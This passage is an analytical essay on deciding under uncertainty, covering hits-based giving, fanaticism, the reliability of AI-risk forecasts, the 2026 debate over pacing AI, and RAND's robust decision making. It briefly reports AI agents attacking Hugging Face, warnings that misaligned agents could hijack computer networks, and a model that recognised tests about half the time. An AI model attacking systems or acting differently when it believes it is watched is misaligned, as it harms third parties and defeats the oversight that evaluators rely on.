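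Hurford and Davis, in *Lessons for estimating cost effectiveness of vaccines*, judged the group as a whole merely "okay". They also reported that a misplaced bracket had changed their estimate sixfold, and that a forgotten consideration had moved it twentyfold in the other direction. Their comparison with bed nets is therefore shaky, but it gives donors good reason to calculate whether a famous breakthrough was cost-effective before assuming that it was.

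### Where the comparison with investors breaks down

Venture capitalists buy shares in many young companies and expect a few of them to produce most of the profit. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, about 40 percent of their deals return less than the money invested. In the best funds, about a fifth of the deals bring in 90 percent of the returns. These funds lose money on a larger share of their deals than some less successful funds do, but their big wins return about 70 times the investment, compared with about 20 times at average funds.

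These figures support Karnofsky's claim that a funder can have a high failure rate and still get excellent results. They also show how much depends on picking the right projects. Hurford warned in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* that a hits-based funder that selects projects poorly is in effect giving at random, and should expect about the average result for its field. That average may be worse than what a well-tested health charity achieves.

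The comparison between grants and investments fails when a project does harm. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* pointed out that shareholders in a limited company can't lose more than they put in, however much damage the company does to others. But a grant can leave the world worse off than if the donor had kept the money, for instance by paying for a dangerous virology experiment or intensifying competition between AI companies.

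If the risky grant in Karnofsky's example also had a 5 percent chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected benefit would fall from 500 lives saved to 250, half that of the safe grant. With a 10 percent chance of causing those deaths, its expected benefit would be zero.

Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible case is meant to guard against harmful bets, and Coefficient Giving now looks for grants whose worst case is acceptable. This works if the funder can foresee how a project might go wrong. The danger is greater with neglected ideas, because other donors may have rejected some of them after noticing a harm that the enthusiast missed.

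### Telling hits from luck

A philanthropist may wait decades for a result and still not know what caused it, while an investor eventually finds out which companies made money. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, conceded that frequent failure makes learning harder, because a funder who expects most grants to fail learns little when one does.

When huge successes are rare, it also takes a long time to assess a funder's judgement, because neither a long run without one nor a single success is much evidence. If each grant has a 1 percent chance of a huge success, a funder has about a 37 percent chance of seeing none in its first 100 grants. If 100 funders with no special skill each made ten such grants, about ten of them would have at least one huge success.

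Hurford wanted to test the approach on older funders. He and a colleague planned to take the 20 largest funders of foreign aid from 1975 to 2000 and score them on how much they relied on proven programmes or risky bets. They would then choose five large funders of each kind and compare 40 of their grants, rating each grant without knowing who had paid for it. Hurford offered $1,500 for the work and later raised this to $2,000. In August 2017 he reported that the study wasn't feasible in that form, because most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

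*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) checked what had become of 23 speculative grants from an effective altruist fund at least two years after they were made. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, six had gone worse, and Sempere found too little information to judge the other six. He put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which he found disappointing but thought might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. But if a low success rate can be a sign of appropriate risk-taking, the rate alone can't show whether the approach works.

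The value of the successful grants would be better evidence, but it was much harder to measure. One grant of $39,000 went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at a few cents a view. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way.

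Defenders of hits-based giving can reply that funders have other ways to learn, such as predicting what a grantee will do within a year or two and checking whether it happened. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, assessed 743 such predictions by Open Philanthropy staff using measures that included the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, a little better than chance.

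The staff's probabilities were mostly about right, but only slightly more than half of the eight predictions they made with more than 90 percent confidence came true. Staff usually scored their own predictions, which may have inflated the results. The predictions also covered milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months. A funder can use such predictions to check whether a project is on course, but a project can meet all its targets and still do little good.

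### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

A 10 percent chance of saving 5,000 lives is an easy bet to accept, but the same expected value reasoning also supports far stranger bets. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger exploits this reasoning by making an enormous threat. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives a version about charity. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save one life, or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

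Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. It holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure benefit. Most people find this absurd. Some philosophers would avoid it by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. Other people, including many economists, cap how much additional value can count, so that no payoff can make up for a small enough chance.

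Both solutions have awkward consequences. A donor with a guaranteed benefit could be offered a series of trades, each for a gamble with 99 percent of the previous option's chance of success and ten times its payoff. Each trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them the donor has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of winning anything, and further trades can make the chance arbitrarily small. To avoid the fanatical conclusion, the donor must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas generalize this problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, proving that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless about tiny chances, too timid to take a tiny extra risk for an arbitrarily large gain, or inconsistent in how it ranks options.

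Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad choice. One of his arguments is that rejecting fanaticism can make a decision depend on remote events that the decision can't change. For example, if total value has a ceiling, a donor choosing between charities today might first need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because that affects how close the world already is to the ceiling.

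Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a rule against all fanatical choices conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences should not run in a circle. But he doesn't think people have to be fanatics either, because it can be reasonable to have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vastly greater one.

Tarsney also points out that human extinction in the near future is neither certain nor almost impossible, so a donor working to prevent it is usually making a small change to a middling probability, much as a voter does in a close election. This answers the complaint that such donors care only about remote possibilities, but Tarsney thinks the discomfort remains. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. On that figure, lowering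 the probability of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ would save 10²² lives in expectation, and almost nothing else a donor could do would compare.

Hits-based giving requires a funder to accept frequent failure, but not to let astronomical stakes determine every decision. A funder who makes 100 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success like Karnofsky's risky one, can expect about ten successes and is almost certain to have at least one. If the chance were 1 in 10³⁰, no realistic number of grants would make a success likely. Open Philanthropy kept astronomical stakes from determining all its grants by dividing its money among several views of what matters most, including views on which its other causes had relatively little value.

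## The case that governments need reasons the public can check

A government that acts on a bad forecast can stop people from running a business or using a tool they rely on. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments, unlike private funders, need reasons the public can check. They compare forecasts of AI doom to an unexplained forecast of an alien landing.

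### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts people because of a forecast therefore has to explain the forecast to them, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it first. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to bet.

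A government's explanation for a policy matters more when the policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. For example, if a government restricted open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, the people and companies who stand to benefit from them would give up a definite benefit for protection against a danger they may not believe in.

Under this argument, private decision-makers are exempt and low-stakes policies face a lower standard. A government preparing for economic disruption doesn't have to convince every reasonable person that its forecast is right.

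Applied strictly, the principle would rule out much of what governments ordinarily do. Officials have used the social cost of carbon, for example, even though it depends on a discount rate that many reasonable economists reject. The argument works better if governments must always show their reasoning but need stronger reasons for heavier restrictions.

### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of basically three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

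Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

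Even plentiful data may not include events as large as the one being forecast, as titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how often attacks of that size occur. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the line has to continue for another seven. A slight downward bend in the line would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

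Theory can sometimes replace data. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid forecasts combine theory with data. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but they must then guess how much the brain uses. The result also has no bearing on whether people could control such a system.

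That leaves judgement, and estimates based on judgement vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from superforecasters. The wording of a question can change the answer even more. Titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A follow-up gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to express the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of the two answers must be wildly wrong, though trained forecasters may be less affected by wording than these members of the public were.

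### What a track record can show

People might reasonably trust a forecaster who has often been right, even one who can't explain how. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of calling elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about aliens, and that nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. They also say that the usual scores barely change when a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks.

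Forecasters commonly use two scores. One is the Brier score, the squared-error measure from the review of Open Philanthropy's predictions. The other is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast has a logarithmic score of 0, and worse forecasts score lower. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores −0.11 if it happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event no chance scores minus infinity if it happens.

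Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so their forecasts match on 99 questions out of 100. An event with a true probability of 0.1 percent almost certainly won't happen, and when it doesn't, G scores worse than F by 0.009 on the log score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.

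Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G with the log score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

To check this, call G's floor ε, so that ε is 0.01 here. Averaged over all questions, F's lead per question is about ε²/4 on the log score and ε³/3 on the Brier score. If d is this average lead and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question, the number of questions needed is roughly

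N = 2.7 × s² / d².

In the essay's version, F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck in which events each drew, and this luck doesn't shrink as ε does. N therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, these expressions equal a hundred million and a trillion. The essay leaves out the constants, which raise the first figure to about 2 billion.

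A sensible test would give both forecasters the same questions, so that luck cancels out wherever they give the same answer. For the log score, s² then falls to about ε²/4, which is also d, so N is 2.7 × 4/ε², or about 11/ε². For the Brier score, N is about 8/ε².

| Set-up, with a floor of 1% | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster answers different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
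| Both answer the same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Both answer the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures are rough because they assume the scores follow a bell curve and because they depend on very few surprises. Among 110,000 questions, only about five events with true probabilities below 1 percent would happen.

No forecaster will answer 110,000 questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ordinary tournaments. The last row fits their argument less well. The two forecasters differ only on questions where G answers 1 percent, so a tester could focus on those and would need about a thousand. Detecting gross exaggeration would take even fewer. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of them happens.

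So it is possible, though hard, to detect when someone exaggerates small risks. This doesn't answer the objection about elections and aliens, because a forecaster could prove reliable across a thousand forecasts of unlikely coups and bank failures and still have no idea about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think the log score pushes estimates higher still because it penalizes underestimates so severely. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million. The answer with the best expected score is the average, about 0.5 percent, even though the forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that the true risk is 5,000 times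 smaller than that.

This last complaint is weak. A government that weighs expected losses needs exactly that average, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. The concern about who becomes a forecaster is better founded, though the essay doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor do want forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests of AI ability or effects on the economy. These events are frequent enough for forecasters to build a relevant record, but they are difficult to define. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would rather see forecasts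 of changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, although these are harder to define.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that covers legal scholarship, infers that even if superintelligence does become dangerous one day, rules written for it now will have addressed the wrong problem. The reviewer notes that Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed, and not laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

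In 2024 they could simply ask other people for evidence, but their 2025 essay predicts that AI will be a normal technology. That is also a disputed forecast, and a government that relied on it would owe the public reasons too. They do have some reasons. New abilities take time to affect the economy because companies must build products and reorganise work around them, and so far growth and unemployment look ordinary. But as they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise, so this evidence is little help in judging the risk of misuse.

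In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

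Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such measures would work. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They have had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI needs no equivalent material, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They would instead work on making society better able to withstand attacks. Their doubt concerns r in the formula for the decision threshold, the share of the risk that a measure removes. It applies even if the probability of disaster is high, so it doesn't depend on their case against forecasts.

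### Whether doubt favours leaving AI alone

Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that officials will make judgements about the future anyway, and that numbers express those judgements better than words. When 23 NATO officers explained what phrases such as "highly likely" meant to them, their answers varied widely. Numbers also let people see how a forecast changes. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while newspapers were printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February.

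That is a point in favor of forecasting, but the forecasters could watch troop movements and learned within months whether they were right. Stating a forecast as a number also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

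The defenders have a better argument, which is that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on what would change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at one in a million might agree that they would both worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off America's electricity for a day. They may also disagree about how likely such an attack is, but events can settle that disagreement, so it is more useful to an official than the two original numbers.

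A reader who commented on the 2024 essay raised a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they could know this. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do good if it is high. The reader is right that the true risk isn't necessarily tiny just because a 10 percent estimate is baseless. Bad forecasts can't justify a ban on AI development or confidence that continuing it is safe.

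Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case against restrictions on the burden of proof. In a footnote, they place that burden on those who want to limit freedom, and for that reason they set aside the ways forecasts might be too low. This rule is sensible for most of what governments do, because without it an official could ban almost anything by imagining a terrible enough consequence.

But developers may be imposing risks on others too. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the industry was betting "with our lives", according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). If he is right, AI companies are more like a drug maker, which has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, than like a publisher, which needs no permission to print. Which comparison fits depends partly on how dangerous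 AI is, which is the question the burden of proof was supposed to let governments avoid, so neither side can win the argument just by assigning the burden to the other.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what a policy would change. For asteroids, it makes sense to ask how likely an impact is if nobody does anything. AI has no such starting point, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who gives a 3 percent chance of doom has already assumed some safety work and regulation, usually without saying how much. An official therefore can't learn from the number what a new law would achieve, even if the forecast is perfectly reliable, unless the forecaster gives one probability with the law and another without it.

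The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest reporting confidence separately from probability as a partial remedy. An analyst might give a 50 percent chance both to a coin landing heads and to a hostile country having a secret weapons site, but the two estimates should be treated differently. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have the analyst also report how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction forecasts rest on poor evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

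The remaining item, how much the estimate might change, is a problem for them because they suspect that little evidence could shift people's views about AI extinction. If so, an official gains little by waiting for better forecasts and will have to decide with roughly the ones available now.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

The question became practical in autumn 2026. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* traces the dispute to July, when a public letter called attention to the pace of AI development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the calls for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

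Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought AI was starting to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. Neither reason was a probability of extinction. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group of misaligned agents could build a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

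Some of this meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. The attack happened, and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated it and published its findings in August. The warning has a date, so by September 2027 people will know whether such an attack has occurred. But Amodei said only that such an attack could happen, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't.

The benefit he expects from slowing down is much harder to check. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes his belief that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The reduction depends on how quickly researchers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and nobody has a track record of predicting that speed.

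President Trump refused. He said he was concerned about losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is also a forecast. It assumes that China would catch up if American companies slowed down, and that the country in front will gain a decisive advantage. Alberto disputes the first assumption because he thinks China is too far behind. A strict burden of proof would still let Trump's forecast go unexamined, since leaving companies alone restricts nobody. That seems a fault in the rule, because being wrong about China could do as much harm as being wrong about AI.

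On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Because it applies only to those who chose to sign, it needs far less public justification than a law. Narayanan and Kapoor's exemption for private decision-makers would cover it.

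However, the exemption is of limited use to companies that want to slow down. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win over its customers and researchers, so no company wants to go first. Companies could agree to slow down together, but Infobae notes that Amodei's plan for this would require exempting them from American antitrust law. Only the government can do that, and it would then owe the public a reason for letting competitors agree to limit what they sell.

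### The proposals for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation on 30 November. He argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

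Judged by Kapoor and Narayanan's three features, the waiting period is a mixed case. It is precautionary, because it responds to a danger that has mostly not materialised. But Congress would pass it in the normal way, and it would fall on the companies building the AI systems, which are directly responsible if a system escapes their control. A ban on open models to stop terrorists from misusing them would instead burden people who had done nothing wrong. The waiting period therefore needs less justification than the ban, even if the forecasts behind both are equally shaky.

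The evaluators best meet the demand for reasons the public can check. Under the plan Amodei announced in September, they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Published findings let people judge the danger without having to trust Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome. The company went public in November, and its shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the new essay, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

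The power to block models is a harder case. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. He would rather have the government decide if the reasons will be disputable whoever decides, which directly answers Narayanan and Kapoor.

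Lifland himself thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Using its model, his group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which the group estimates would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days. Lifland stresses that the two-month estimate is very uncertain. Still, estimates like these address how much difference a measure would make, which a probability of doom alone does not.

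Other critics object to Amodei's assumption that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright. Casar's reason, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), is that such AI would be too powerful for humans to control. A ban is the strictest restriction proposed, and it rests on the kind of claim Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can yet support.

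Supporters of government action also appeal to public opinion. Rodriguez, for example, reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A majority can give a law democratic authority, but Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is meant to protect people who disagree, and telling them they are outnumbered doesn't give them a reason for the law. Rodriguez's account of tests on OpenAI's model Astra is better evidence, because other researchers can try to repeat the finding. The model correctly identified that it was being tested about half the time, which made its good behaviour less reassuring.

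*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by early December Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. They may do better in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January, as *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes. Lawmakers who take them up will have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the waiting period. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer who prefers pacing to a pause, argued on ChinaTalk in September that nobody can measure where the frontier is.

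## The case for plans that hold up under many forecasts

Lawmakers who can't agree on how dangerous AI is may still agree on what to do about it. Analysts of deep uncertainty advise them to compare how each plan would turn out under many forecasts instead of arguing over one probability. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have turned this advice into a method called robust decision making.

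Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast choosing a plan that holds up under many forecasts with "predict-then-act", in which people agree on the best forecast and then choose the plan that suits it. They accept that predict-then-act works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, they say, people either argue about the forecasts and never get to the solutions, or pick a plan that fails when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

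More discussion may not bring agreement about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### How robust decision making works

The method starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan would fail. RAND used it for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which sells water wholesale in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency made a 25-year plan to use 75 percent more groundwater and increase its use of recycled water by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change, so RAND helped the agency test it in 2007.

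First, the people involved set out their goals, options and what they are unsure about. The agency wanted to keep down the combined cost of carrying out the plan and of any water shortages. It would count the plan as a failure if this total was at least 20 percent above its best estimate.

Second, analysts run the plan through a computer model many times, changing the assumptions each time. RAND tried 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and the agency's success in meeting its targets. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

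Third, the analysts look for what the failures have in common. Only three of the six uncertain factors in the water model mattered, and only when they occurred together. Rain and snow had to decrease by at least 10 percent, water soaking into the ground had to decrease by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.

Fourth, they compare possible remedies, and go back to the first step if none is good enough. The agency could keep its plan for the near term, check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown past a set limit, and act if it had. The five-year checks alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding every improvement on the list would have prevented nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. The agency chose the five-year checks, more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which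 together failed in 25 cases.

Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan. They developed the method, so their account is not independent, but it is plausible because the plan postpones much of the spending until water runs short.

The method can also expose an assumption that the answer depends on. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government helped insurers cover very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the law to cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the law saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

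### Choosing the smallest regret

RAND's analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Under a rule called minimax regret, they can choose the plan whose largest regret across the futures is smallest, without assigning probabilities to those futures.

Suppose a funder doesn't know whether advanced AI will arrive soon or late. The funder can spend its money now, save it for later, or do some of each. The payoffs in this table are invented and could stand for any measure of the good done.

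| Plan | Payoff if AI arrives soon | Payoff if AI arrives late | Regret if soon | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Late | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mixed plan holds up best because it is never more than 3 points worse than the best choice. Expected value often gives the same answer. If p is the probability that AI arrives soon, the early plan has an expected payoff of 2 + 8p, the late plan 8 − 8p and the mixed plan 6 + p. The mixed plan is best whenever p is between about 22 and 57 percent, so two advisers who put p at 30 and 50 percent can both recommend it without settling their disagreement.

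### When there is no good middle option

Now suppose splitting the money leaves too little for either purpose, so the mixed plan yields only 3 in each future. Its largest regret rises to 7, and the early plan now has the lowest, at 6.

This weaker mixed plan never has the highest expected payoff. The early and late plans both have an expected payoff of 5 when p is 37.5 percent, and at any other probability one of them does better. The choice therefore depends on whether early arrival is more than 37.5 percent likely. The dispute about the forecast still matters, but it is narrower because nobody has to name a date or an exact probability.

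Minimax regret still selects a plan here, but not always a sensible one. It selects the early plan even if everyone agrees that early arrival is only 10 percent likely, which gives the early plan an expected payoff of 2.8 and the late plan 7.2.

A funder can check whether a good middle option exists by finding the probability at which the two specialised plans tie and asking whether the mixed plan beats them there. In this example, the mixed plan's payoffs must satisfy

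0.375 × (payoff if soon) + 0.625 × (payoff if late) > 5.

The first mixed plan scores about 6.4 and passes, while the second scores 3 and fails. Robustness removes the need for a forecast only when some plan passes a test like this. Even then, someone nearly certain about the date may prefer a specialised plan.

People can sometimes invent a better middle option. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes planners comparing flood walls, who might use a first round of analysis to find an arrangement of walls that nobody had considered. A large funder can divide its grants, as Coefficient Giving does when it hedges across timelines. Laws are harder to divide, because a pause that covers half of the leading AI companies, for example, might achieve much less than half of what a pause covering all of them would.

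### Good enough in most futures

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. In the example with the weaker mixed plan, we could add a fourth plan that yields 0 if AI arrives soon and 11 if it arrives late. The early plan's largest regret would then rise from 6 to 9 and the mixed plan's from 7 to 8, while the other two plans would each have a largest regret of 10. Adding a plan that the rule doesn't choose would therefore change its choice from the early plan to the mixed plan, which isn't the best choice at any probability.

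Supporters of plans that hold up under many forecasts prefer a version of a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes the rule as deciding what outcome is good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare choosing plans that hold up under many forecasts to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology does best under 60 percent of forecasts, and the tax alone does best under 40 percent. If each forecast counts as one vote for the policy that does best under it, the combined policy wins. But if there are two versions of the combined policy, one with larger subsidies, they may get 30 percent each and lose to the tax. If each forecast instead counts as a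 vote for every policy that does acceptably well under it, most of the votes for one combined version will presumably be matched by votes for the other, so the two versions don't split the vote.

This works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" by regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best one available, partly because officials want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is also better suited to catastrophes. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and no policy could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

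The difficulty is that whoever sets the standard can decide which plan wins. If a payoff of 5 is good enough, the original mixed plan passes in both futures and the other two pass in one each. If the standard is 8, the mixed plan passes in neither. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that some voting methods need no such standard and may work better, which they call the strongest obstacle to their defence of the rule.

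They also point out that nobody can yet show from experience that robust satisficing leads to good long-term policy, because the results will take decades to appear. Existing studies of RAND's tools look at how decision-makers use and perceive them.

### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

To say that one plan succeeds in more futures than another, an analyst has to count them, and counting them equally looks a lot like treating them as equally likely. Choosing which futures to include is therefore close to choosing a forecast. The water agency's plan failed in about 120 of 200 cases, but it would have failed in fewer if more of those cases had been wet, even with the same plan and the same climate. Similarly, a plan designed for early AI will look robust if AI arrives soon in eight of the ten futures on the list, and fragile if it does so in only two.

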